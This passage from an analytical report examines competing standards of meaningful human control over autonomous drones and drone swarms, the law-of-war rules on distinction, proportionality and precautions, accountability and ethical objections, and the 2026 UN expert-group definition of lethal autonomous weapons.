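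They were partly responding to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that had proposed a far stricter standard in 2014. Under ICRAC's standard, a commander must be fully aware of the target area and able to react to any change there, have enough time to deliberate about the target, and be able to abort the attack quickly. The salvo and the search both fail this standard, and even the marked vehicle passes only if the pilot can still call off the drone after releasing it.

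### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory from the philosophy of free will. According to the theory, people control their actions in the morally important sense if they act from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug may cause an injury without that kind of control. The paper extends the idea to machines with two conditions.

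The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can check this by asking what would happen if the facts were different: for example, whether the system would detect children if they were at the target, and whether the attack would then change.

Good test results don't guarantee tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs with great accuracy. It had actually learned to detect snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A drone that recognised every tank in its trials might similarly have learned to detect churned-up mud, which would be dangerous on farmland.

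The *tracing* condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where responsibility for a crash traces back to the earlier decision to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the software's limits but consider its use the commander's problem, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software, nobody meets the condition.

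The salvo largely meets the tracing condition, because a drone that flies to coordinates is easy to understand. The tracking condition is harder to meet, since nothing that happens at the depot after launch can change the attack. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that a system can be under control while it serves bad aims. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law and gets the result he wanted.

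By this standard, a planner who would have cancelled the strike if a school party had arrived lacks control over the salvo, because the drones cannot respond to that reason, while a planner who doesn't care who is at the depot may have full control, because he has no such reason for the drones to respond to. That makes sense as a theory of responsibility, but a requirement for meaningful control would not by itself protect civilians from someone willing to kill them.

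The marked-vehicle case meets both conditions until the pilot releases the drone. In the search case, the software would have to detect anything the commander would consider a reason to hold fire, such as a family sheltering behind a tank. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted in 2018 that existing systems could do this in unstructured surroundings. But they do not require a human decision shortly before every attack, and suggest simplifying the surroundings instead. With separate lanes, a driverless car would never have to deal with cyclists. Similarly, a drone would have fewer moral reasons to track in an area without civilians.

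### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

The most practical account comes from Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) produced with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It starts from the fact that something in the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The user must still be reasonably certain of its effects and exercise judgement over the use of force. Three kinds of measure can help:

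- limits on the weapon, including its types of target, area, operating time, warhead and fail-safe mechanisms
- control of the environment, such as exclusion zones at sea or barriers and warnings on land
- human supervision, with the ability to veto a strike or deactivate the weapon.

The salvo falls outside this framework because people fixed its targets. The attack on the marked vehicle counts as remote control as long as the pilot really deliberates. The search does well on the first kind of measure, since tanks are a narrow class and its area and time are limited. It does badly on the other two, because nobody can supervise drones without a link, and a public warning that cleared the farmland of civilians would also prompt the tank crews to leave.

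In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and on using autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2022) proposes a combination of limits. These include targeting only objects that are military by nature, restricting how long, where and on what scale the weapons operate, using them only where there are no civilians, and ensuring effective supervision and timely deactivation.

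The ban on targeting people wouldn't stop drones from attacking a tank and killing its crew, because the target would be the vehicle. Boulanin and colleagues give a practical reason for this distinction. Whether someone may lawfully attack a person can change within moments as that person's behaviour changes, and a target profile built from physical features can't capture that. A tank's military nature doesn't change in this way. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would also have excluded the probable target in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, a propane tank at a petrol station, however well the software recognised it.

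If the 30-minute search is predictable enough to avoid the first ban, it meets the ICRC's limits on target, area and time. It is less clear whether the search could be acceptable without supervision, because the ICRC calls for a combination of limits and does not rank them.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding carefully to launch, even if he can't affect the attack afterwards, whereas "control" suggests that he still can. The word "appropriate" also lets the required level of judgment vary with the situation.

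The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because the phrase comes with detailed requirements. Horowitz and Scharre list realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, time limits, protection against tampering, a clear interface, procedures for switching functions on and off, and training. All three attacks could meet this standard. The search would need the most testing and probably the most senior approval.

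Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, is more specific about what to assess. It recommends judging whether a weapon is under meaningful human control by three factors: time, geography and discernment. On the first two, a weapon limited to 30 minutes and 25 square kilometres compares well with one allowed to operate for a whole day anywhere along a front. The assessment of discernment, which presumably means how well the weapon distinguishes its targets from everything else, would depend on the tests.

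### Is the last button the wrong place to look?

All these accounts give special weight to the person who launches the weapon or approves the strike. Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, objects that armies spread control over many people and stages. Boulanin and colleagues cite her work and accept that commanders, planners and operators each control part of what happens. Before a pilot takes off with orders to bomb a target, staff may have spent weeks studying it, and lawyers and senior officers may have reviewed it. Anyone who studied only the pilot's final action would miss most of the decisions.

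This view could reverse the usual ranking of the three attacks. The salvo may have involved the most human control, because many people had time to check the depot and estimate the damage. The attack on the marked vehicle may have involved the least, if one tired pilot decided in three seconds that it was a legitimate target.

The 2003 Patriot shootdowns also support Ekelhof's objection. The British Tornado was lost mainly because of faults in design, training and equipment, none of which would have been fixed by improving human control over the final decision to fire.

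Boulanin and colleagues reply that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace measures that let users judge the particular attack when they carry it out. Planners can establish that a depot supplies the enemy's army, but they can't know who will be standing at its gate in eight hours. When drones search for their own targets, planners also don't know which objects the drones will strike. The argument for distributed control is therefore good for fixed targets whose surroundings change little, but much weaker for weapons that find their own targets.

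### Where the accounts agree and split

The verdicts below apply the accounts to the three attacks as described above, with no link to the salvo or the search drones.

| Account | Fixed-coordinate salvo | Marked vehicle | 30-minute search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes; Article 36 | Doubtful after a long flight | Yes | Perhaps, against a group the commander already knows is there |
| ICRAC, 2014 | No | Only if the pilot can still abort | No |
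| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, with good information | Yes | Possibly, with good information and thorough tests |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing yes; tracking depends on what the planner cares about | Yes, up to release | Possible in principle, but difficult |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Outside the framework | Yes, if the pilot deliberates | Doubtful without supervision or a cleared area |
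| ICRC | Outside the position | Outside the position | Not banned if predictable, but lacks supervision |
| "Appropriate" human judgment | Yes | Yes | Yes, with tests, time limits and training |
| Distributed control (Ekelhof) | Yes, if the planning was careful | Depends on the orders behind the pilot | Depends on planning and tests |

The accounts come closest to agreeing on the case of the marked vehicle, in which a person looked at a particular object and decided to destroy it, and little could change before the drone arrived.

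Horowitz and Scharre disagree with Article 36 about the salvo because they differ on whether control has to last until impact. Their disagreement about the search is over whether choosing a class of object and a place amounts to choosing a target. Horowitz and Scharre can accept that it does, given enough information, but Article 36 can accept it only when somebody has already assessed the group that the class and place specify.

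The search is under better control than the salvo in that it can rely on more recent information. If the commander checked the farmland just before launch, his information is never more than half an hour old, while the salvo's planners rely on information at least 16 times as old. A ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit the search but not the salvo, while a requirement for up-to-date information could do the reverse.

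### One click for several weapons

Most of these accounts were written before 2021 with a single weapon in mind. Recent trials with groups of drones show where they need more detail. In Auterion's Maryland demonstration, five drones hit one tank, which was clearly one attack. But the operator in Hawaii marked four vehicles and had to make four judgements.

Counting attacks is harder when software marks the vehicles and a person approves them all at once. Article 36 wrote in 2013 that one attack may include several objects, but that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration. By that standard, an operator could approve a strike on a column of tanks on a road with one click, because the column could count as a single attack. If six vehicles were scattered across a district, the operator would be approving six attacks with that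 click, after considering perhaps one of them.

Roff and Moyes worry that autonomous weapons will gradually stretch the meaning of "attack" until it covers objects that are far apart and share only their type. An army could then describe a week of strikes on armoured vehicles across a province as one attack, approve it once and claim to have controlled it. They insist on human control at the tactical level to prevent this.

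The number of drones also needs more attention. Most of the verdicts in the table would be the same for a search with two drones or 200, although the ICRC lists the scale of use among its limits, and Boulanin and colleagues expect a user to know how many munitions an attack can deliver. Scale matters because drones with the same software can all make the same mistake. A rule requiring drones to be released in stages would limit the damage.

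### Too vague, too strict or too easy to satisfy?

Critics have called "meaningful human control" vague since the phrase appeared. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only seems to solve the problem. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even its supporters have not settled what it requires.

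Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague, and that "meaningful" marks a gap that governments have to fill through negotiation. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) also defends the term's "constructive ambiguity", while agreeing that somebody has to supply the content. That was a good defence when talks were beginning, but it doesn't help anyone apply a rule. Two armies could carry out the same 30-minute search and disagree about whether it gave them meaningful control, and the phrase wouldn't settle which was right.

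Horowitz and Scharre make the opposite complaint against ICRAC, that the standard is so strict it condemns weapons everyone accepts. Soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and they have never been able to call back a rock after throwing it.

The objection doesn't affect accounts that ask only for adequate information. Article 36 discussed ship-mounted anti-missile systems in its original paper and noted the usual argument for them, that operators understand the sensors and control where and for how long the system is active. It wanted governments to define those limits because it feared armies would otherwise loosen them. Roff and Moyes also question how far existing practice should set the standard, since people's control over many accepted weapons is already limited. The comparison with the catapult is weakest for long-range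 drones. It would be absurd to require that users be able to abort a stone that lands within seconds, but a drone that flies for eight hours gives them plenty of time to change their minds, and engineers have shown that they can fit one with a radio.

Finally, an army could satisfy the standard in name only, by having a human fire every shot without controlling anything that matters. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on.

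The word "meaningful" was chosen to exclude cases where a person merely rubber-stamps the computer's choice. Boulanin and colleagues say a weapon used this way is really an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. Enforcing this exclusion is much harder than defining it, because careful and automatic approval look the same from outside, and the same officer may give both in one night as the queue of proposals grows.

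An army could at least measure the difference by recording how long reviewers spend on each proposal, how many they reject and how many planted false targets they catch. None of the accounts sets a minimum for any of these measures.

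## Is it lawful and right to let drones choose their targets?

The law of war doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing a target. Its main treaty on attacks, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, never mentions human control. It deals with what attackers aim at, how much civilian harm they expect, and what they do to reduce it (ICRC, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*). The United States never ratified the treaty, but *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats its rules on precautions in attack as customary law, which binds every state.

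Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military objectives. An object counts as one if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank always contributes by its nature, while a petrol station contributes only if the enemy's forces depend on it. If it is unclear whether a house or school is in military use, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

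Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected "concrete and direct" military advantage. Because both are judged by what was expected before the attack, an attack can be unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody.

Under the precautions in Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit.

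None of these rules prohibits a weapon just because software selects the target. But recognising a military object correctly is not enough to satisfy them. Israel's Harpy, as Horowitz points out, will destroy a radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school, so somebody has to make sure beforehand that there is no school.

### One attack or a hundred?

The three duties apply to "each attack" (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026), but the Protocol doesn't specify how large one attack may be. It defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".

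Suppose planners send 100 drones at an air base and its surroundings. They expect to destroy ten bombers and kill four civilians, three of them beside a fuel lorry parked outside a clinic. If the raid counts as one attack, the planners weigh four deaths against ten bombers, and the raid may be proportionate. If each drone's strike counts as a separate attack, they have to weigh three deaths against the value of the lorry, and that strike is probably disproportionate.

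When they ratified the Protocol, Britain and several other states declared that they would judge military advantage from the attack as a whole. This supports counting the raid as one attack, but the planners still have to take feasible precautions, and removing one drone from a raid of 100 is nearly always feasible. Whether the raid counts as one attack or many therefore matters less when people have chosen every target, because they can find the lorry in the plan and remove it. They can't do this when drones search an area for targets, because nobody can identify the bad strike in advance.

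The Protocol classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a town as a single objective. The classic case is area bombing, in which aircraft flatten a district to hit a few factories. A commander who releases drones over a district with six scattered rocket launchers has likewise defined his target as a district. He could reply that each drone hits one launcher and spares the streets in between, which is the rule's purpose. That reply is good if the software works, but weak if nearly half the objects it picks are civilian, as in the earlier example of a district with 2,000 civilian vehicles. The rule applies only where civilians are concentrated, so it would not restrict the same search over open farmland.

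### Who weighs the harm when nobody knows the target?

A commander who sends drones to search an area for targets can't weigh the civilian harm at each target against its military value, because he doesn't yet know what the targets will be. Pollard (2024), in *Regulating armed swarms under international law*, judges such attacks from the moment a commander authorises them and concludes that many autonomous swarm deployments would break the proportionality rule.

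The commander could judge the expected deaths by their average across all strikes, but this could allow a strike that an officer who saw it on a screen might well refuse. Suppose he expects his drones to find 20 tanks, 19 of them alone in fields and one next to a farmhouse with five people inside. The average would be a quarter of a death per tank, which sounds acceptable, but the strike beside the farmhouse would kill five people to destroy one tank. The commander could make some of these judgments before launch by setting a stricter limit, such as no strikes within 200 metres of a building. That would protect the people in the farmhouse, but it would rule out a few lawful targets and would not protect civilians away from buildings, such as a family hiding in a ditch.

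Software might also weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Masahiro Kurosaki, a legal scholar whom Jensen cites, argues that the proportionality rule developed around the judgement of a reasonable commander but isn't tied to it. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, says this is hard because software needs precise labels to learn from, whereas the legal terms are vague, perhaps deliberately, so that people can apply them to the context and argue about the decision afterwards. For example, there is no agreed limit on how many civilians an attack on a tank may kill.

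Attacking with many drones adds another problem, because the military advantage that could justify civilian harm shrinks as the attack succeeds. Destroying the first tank may stop an assault, while destroying the twentieth may make no difference. A drone that can't communicate can't track how many of the others have hit.

Software that chooses targets can also determine how much force is used. Military staff normally match the weapon to the size and hardness of the target before an attack. According to the Lieber Institute's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones*, using drones of this kind would leave part of that work until the attack is under way. If the software sends three drones at one lorry, for example, it also determines how much explosive goes off near the people nearby.

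### Calling off an attack that nobody can reach

Article 57 also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The Protocol assigns other precautions to "those who plan or decide", but it doesn't specify who must carry out this one or to whom the facts must become apparent.

On a narrow reading, the duty to stop an attack ends at launch if nobody can recall the weapon. Jensen accepts this for missiles and field guns and quotes Horowitz and Scharre's comparison with the catapult, but that comparison fits an eight-hour drone flight poorly. Attackers would also benefit from staying ignorant under the narrow reading, because an attacker with no radio link and no scout never learns anything that would oblige him to stop.

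The duty to choose weapons carefully partly closes this gap. If an army has Shaheds with and without radios, and the target is in a town, planners may already breach that duty when they choose the ones nobody can recall. Russia now has both kinds. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre, adds that a higher risk to civilians generally demands more care. Planners should therefore take more care over a raid of 500 drones than over a raid of five.

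Jensen holds autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than missiles. He says they must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using either outside information or what their own sensors detect. A drone that has no link and recognises only tanks could not call off its attack if a family took cover behind a tank. Jensen is among the scholars most willing to accept autonomous targeting, but the quadcopters that reportedly flew near Bakhmut, with no video and no way for anyone to intervene, would probably fail his test.

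### Does the law already require a person near the strike?

Jensen thinks Article 57 prescribes an analysis but leaves open who or what performs it. He argues that the standard should be the best possible application of the law, even if a machine provides it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who argued in 2019 that operating a weapon manually has no intrinsic value. On this reading, the main safeguard is the weapons review under Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Jensen would repeat the review for weapons that learn after they enter service.

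The ICRC takes the opposite view, in statements that Jensen also quotes. It holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make context-specific judgements, and that the design of any AI must allow them to. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models behave in simulated military decisions, also interprets Article 57 as requiring humans to plan and decide on attacks.

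The wording only partly supports the ICRC's position. "Those who plan or decide" presumably meant people in 1977, but people can plan and decide hours before the weapon arrives. The record of the negotiations doesn't settle how close to the strike they must be. The dispute over the phrase was about rank. The Swiss delegation complained that it could burden junior officers with a responsibility that belonged to the high command, but according to the official commentary, most delegations wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat.

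The Protocol seems to require a human decision without specifying when it must be made. The timing depends on the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. If a planner could easily check the target again an hour before impact, the law arguably requires that check, but its requirements are less clear when jamming makes another check impossible.

Weapons reviews are a weaker safeguard than Jensen's argument needs. He concedes that states do not always carry them out, and the Protocol doesn't oblige states to publish the results. A reviewer who tests one drone may also miss what 500 do together. Burak Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), agrees that the law needs no rewriting but wants reviewers to examine how a swarm combines its drones' readings into one decision. Oktenli also wants them to be able to identify the human judgement in each of the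 swarm's modes before it flies. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on states reviewing their own weapons honestly.

### Who answers for a wrong strike?

A lawful weapon may still be wrong to use. In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fighting justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. If an autonomous weapon kills surrendering soldiers, there may be no such person. Its programmers may have warned that it could make such mistakes, the commander could not have predicted this one, and punishing a machine is pointless. *Warfare* (2026) sets out a criminal-law version of the argument, in which the threat of prosecution can't encourage responsible use because a machine has no guilty mind.

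The usual reply to the accountability gap is that a drone is a tool that somebody decided to use. Horowitz suggests holding commanders responsible for their robots roughly as armies hold them responsible for their troops. He admits that this could be unfair to a commander whose weapon malfunctioned, but it would give commanders a strong reason to use only weapons they trust in that situation. He notes that nobody was personally held accountable for the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, so the gap is not unique to autonomous drones. Laura Dickinson, cited by Jensen, says military inquiries and administrative sanctions can work where criminal law fails because most crimes require proof of intent.

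These replies are convincing for one drone and one commander. In a swarm, responsibility also depends on the design, and Oktenli describes three patterns:

- Each drone in a small group has to meet its own threshold before the group engages. In the early Ukrainian teams that worked roughly like this, people confirmed the strikes, so an investigator could trace who decided.
- A large raid succeeds if enough drones get through. No single drone's conduct then shows whether the raid was lawful.
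- One drone leads and the rest follow. The decision is easy to locate, but an enemy who deceives the leader misleads them all.

Oktenli recommends keeping records that nobody can alter afterwards. The records could show the software's confidence level and whether its sensor readings were consistent, but not whether the sensors had been fed false information.

Sparrow's argument supports a rule requiring a named responsible officer for every launch, assigned beforehand, more than it supports a complete ban. That rule would be fair only if the officer could predict roughly what the drones would do, because an officer who couldn't would just be a scapegoat.

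### Does being killed by a machine wrong the victim?

Some critics would object even to a drone that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, wrote in 2013 that life-and-death decisions in war "may require compassion and intuition". The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". On this view, people have a right not to be killed by the decision of a machine that cannot understand what a death means.

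Horowitz replies that this may romanticise war. He doubts that a bullet from a machine is worse than burning to death or dying in a cruise-missile strike. Killing has been impersonal and industrial since at least the nineteenth century. On the first day of the Somme, when Britain suffered nearly 60,000 casualties, the gunners on both sides did not consider their victims one by one.

The argument is stronger if the wrong lies in letting software choose whom to kill and whom to spare, something artillery doesn't do. This version applies to drones that hunt people, as the quadcopters near Bakhmut reportedly did, but hardly at all to drones that hunt radars or empty vehicles. Horowitz likewise sees less of a problem with attacks on ships and aircraft on a clear battlefield than with attacks in a city.

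### Could machines show more restraint than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could reduce war crimes. Soldiers kill unnecessarily out of rage, revenge, fear and exhaustion. A machine has none of these, and because its own survival doesn't matter, it doesn't have to shoot first when unsure.

A drone shows only the restraint programmed into it. A soldier may spare an enemy who is putting down his weapon or looks about to give up, while a drone will kill that person unless someone has built it to recognise surrender. A soldier can also refuse an illegal order, such as one to destroy everything in an area, but a drone will carry it out.

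Arkin's comparison also fits infantry better than drone pilots, who are usually some distance from the fighting and have less reason to fire out of fear. Software would have to do better than a tired person at a screen. That might not be difficult, since Russian operators struck a Ukrainian train and a bus even though they apparently had live video of both. Testing Arkin's claim would require error rates for pilots and software on the same mix of targets, but those rates would not show what either does under orders to attack civilians.

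### Does a country under invasion have a stronger claim?

Autonomous drones keep working under jamming and, as McAuliffe notes, reduce the number of operators a large fleet needs. A country fighting a more populous invader could argue that a ban would favour the side with more people. This argument is serious and gets stronger as the number of drones grows.

The law of war applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. Additional Protocol I lets a state defending its territory against invasion destroy crops and water supplies in the parts it still controls, if military necessity is imperative. Article 57 has no such exception, so being invaded does not relax the precautions a state must take in its attacks.

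Any moral exemption would also be hard to limit to the defender, because the invader can copy the technology. Ukraine perhaps has the best claim to an exemption, but officially it still requires a person to verify targets. According to McAuliffe, Russia counts the ability to set a system's parameters or switch it off as human control.

With terminal guidance, a person marks the target and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, which already gives a defender much of the protection against jamming that full autonomy would. The argument that an invaded country needs drones that choose their own targets is most persuasive where terminal guidance is not enough, such as against a mass of armoured vehicles crossing land that civilians have left, but it does not justify sending the same drones into a town.

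### Can numbers make drones weapons of mass destruction?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to the scale of killing that autonomous weapons allow. He helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill people. Kallenborn (2020) writes in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that Russell wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction automatically, "because you can launch as many as you want". Shooting thousands of people used to take many killers, some of whom might refuse or tell others, but a small group could kill that many if software found the victims.

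Kallenborn partly agrees. He classes armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill very large numbers of people and can't adequately distinguish civilians from soldiers. The label matters because treaties keep weapons of mass destruction off the seabed and out of space, and because it affects public opinion. In a 2012 poll, 17% of Americans wanted military involvement in Syria, but 63% would have supported it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people.

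Russell's second criterion is odd, because better software could stop a weapon from meeting it without making the weapon safer. A swarm that could tell people apart perfectly could be used to kill only the members of one ethnic group or political party. The danger Russell describes comes at least as much from how easily drones can select targets as from how poorly they select them.

Drone payloads are far less powerful than nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. It would take 300,000 Shaheds with 50 kg warheads to carry that weight of explosive, and they would cost $10.5 billion, or $2.1 billion at the lowest estimate of their price. The largest raids so far have used somewhat more than a thousand drones.

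Russell could fairly object that a weapon which finds each victim needs far less explosive. If small drones cost $1,000 each, nine in ten failed or were stopped, and each of the others killed one person, killing 10,000 people would take 100,000 drones and $100 million. Many governments could afford that, but few armed groups could. Kallenborn also expects costs to rise as swarms become more sophisticated. Small drones don't fly far, so someone has to bring them close to the target. Ukraine's security service took 18 months to prepare an attack with 117 drones.

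Defences reduce the threat further. The United Arab Emirates reported engaging more than 2,200 Iranian drones in about six weeks, and eight people died there in the first five. Those drones did not seek out people, and the country had excellent air defences, so a poorer city could suffer far more. But the record shows that launching many drones is not enough to cause mass killing. Kallenborn thinks swarms would be highly effective against unprotected targets but a poor strategic deterrent, because there are many ways to defend against them.

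On this evidence, a state could probably build a drone weapon that fits the term "weapon of mass destruction", but none is known to exist. The claim that killing would need fewer people is sounder than the comparison with nuclear weapons, though a missile crew is small too. The ability of so few people to kill so many individuals selectively would be new.

Opinio Juris' *Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War* (2018) objects to massed drones on the grounds that some will not explode. If 5% of the drones in a 1,000-drone raid failed to explode, they would leave 50 live warheads in fields and streets. Several of the drones Russia launched at Zaporizhzhia in 2026 came down largely intact.

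### Which arguments depend on numbers?

Horowitz found few new ethical problems in autonomous munitions, because a person still launches each one at a target or group of targets. He was more worried about autonomous platforms that patrol for long periods and decide when to fire. This distinction is harder to apply to massed one-way drones. Each is a munition, but 200 of them searching a region for a day would do much the same job as a patrolling platform.

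| Argument | Does it apply to a single autonomous drone? | What do large numbers change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody weighs the harm at each target | Yes | One authorisation covers more unknown targets |
| Treating separate targets in a town as one | Hardly | This becomes a central legal problem |
| Nobody can cancel the attack | Yes, and to pre-programmed drones too | More strikes land before anyone learns of a mistake |
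| Responsibility gap | Yes | Responsibility may be spread across the whole group |
| Dignity | Yes, if it hunts people | Nothing in principle |
| Machine restraint | Yes | Good and bad programming both have larger effects |
| Defence against invasion | Yes, because of jamming | The shortage of pilots makes it stronger |
| Mass destruction | No | The argument depends on them |
| Unexploded warheads | Barely | They add up, with or without autonomy |

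## What have governments agreed?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but have not adopted any binding rules on them. In 2026 they agreed on a definition and a list of principles, and set a further two years to turn these into an instrument, which may or may not be a treaty.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. According to United Nations (2025), the parties asked it in 2023 to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements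 of an instrument", but left the instrument's legal nature open, so diplomats could draft rules without agreeing that they would be binding. Even routine business was difficult. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, a newsletter on the talks.

### The definition of September 2026

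The expert group formally finished its work on Friday 4 September 2026. The meeting ran into the early hours of Saturday, after the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates on Friday evening to "stop the clock". He called the text "a monumental result".

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Shortly before the final session, in den Bosch read out how the group understood this definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that it depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had rejected proposals to go by a system's purpose or main function. The definition excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets", which he explained as a group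 that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. It still applies if people name only a class of target and the system picks the objects.

The definition therefore covers drones sent to find any tank in an area, but not salvoes of ordinary Shaheds or drones locked onto marked tanks. If a commander has seen eight tanks and sends drones against those eight, the exception probably applies, even if the software decides which drone hits which tank. The campaign group Article 36 made almost the same distinction in 2016. The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify. A planner apparently chose the station and the software chose an object there, so Russia could argue that a person had already determined the group of targets.

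The definition also covers more weapons than its critics might expect. Patriot batteries can fire by themselves in automatic mode, so they have the capability even when an operator approves each shot. The same may be true of Auterion's drones if, as the company's chief executive says, they could already attack without the human check. Any later rules would apply to the weapons covered, but being covered wouldn't itself make them illegal.

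Governments still disagree over whether the definition should begin with the word "lethal". SIPRI reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word in earlier rounds, while most states wanted to delete it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* warned against an instrument that left some autonomous weapons unregulated. It also records Austria's view that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions for decades. The American delegation thought the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

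### Control, and the deletions

The text requires "control and human judgment" so that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the drafters to put "human" before both nouns, but in the phrase that delegates later quoted, it appears only before "judgment". Italy's delegate said that people may exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly". Turkey stated for the record that the wording doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

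This wording doesn't settle the disagreement about what counts as meaningful human control. A commander who draws a boundary, names a class of target and launches the drones could claim indirect control, and the delegates described no minimum time for reviewing a target.

Several provisions disappeared in the last two days. On Thursday morning, in den Bosch removed a paragraph that Chile described as a ban on making weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, another automatic transcript). Other provisions were still in the draft on Thursday afternoon, when Peru praised its requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability and its legal reviews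 of modified systems (United Nations transcript). Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would be hard to accept anything weaker, but by Saturday morning it had joined the consensus on a weaker text.

| Missing from the final text | Why it would matter in a large drone attack |
|---|---|
| The ban on manufacture | It would apply before any drone was launched |
| Predictability and reliability | Commanders need both to estimate what 100 drones will hit |
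| Traceability and explainability | Investigators need both to find out why a drone hit a particular object |
| Legal review after modification | One update can change what a whole fleet recognises |
| Human authorisation of material changes to targets or mission | Without it, software could widen its own search |
| Bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people | These would have prohibited particular kinds of weapon outright |

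Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". It says the final version also drops ethical considerations and references to design and development, and refers only to international humanitarian law instead of all international law. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

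The American delegate gave a different explanation the following week, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He or she said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems. Both explanations may be true, because a late objection can leave too little time to reach agreement. The chair moved the most contested paragraphs into informal sessions, so it is hard to tell which country sought each deletion.

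The ICRC welcomed that the text kept control and human judgment and ruled out transferring accountability to a machine. But it called the report a "missed opportunity" because the text mostly restates general principles and gives little operational guidance to the people who develop and use these weapons. For someone planning a raid with 100 search drones, the lack of guidance probably matters more.

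### Two years to "elaborate"

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaigners, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including 66 parties to the CCW. By early September the count was 76, including 70 parties, a majority of the CCW's 128.

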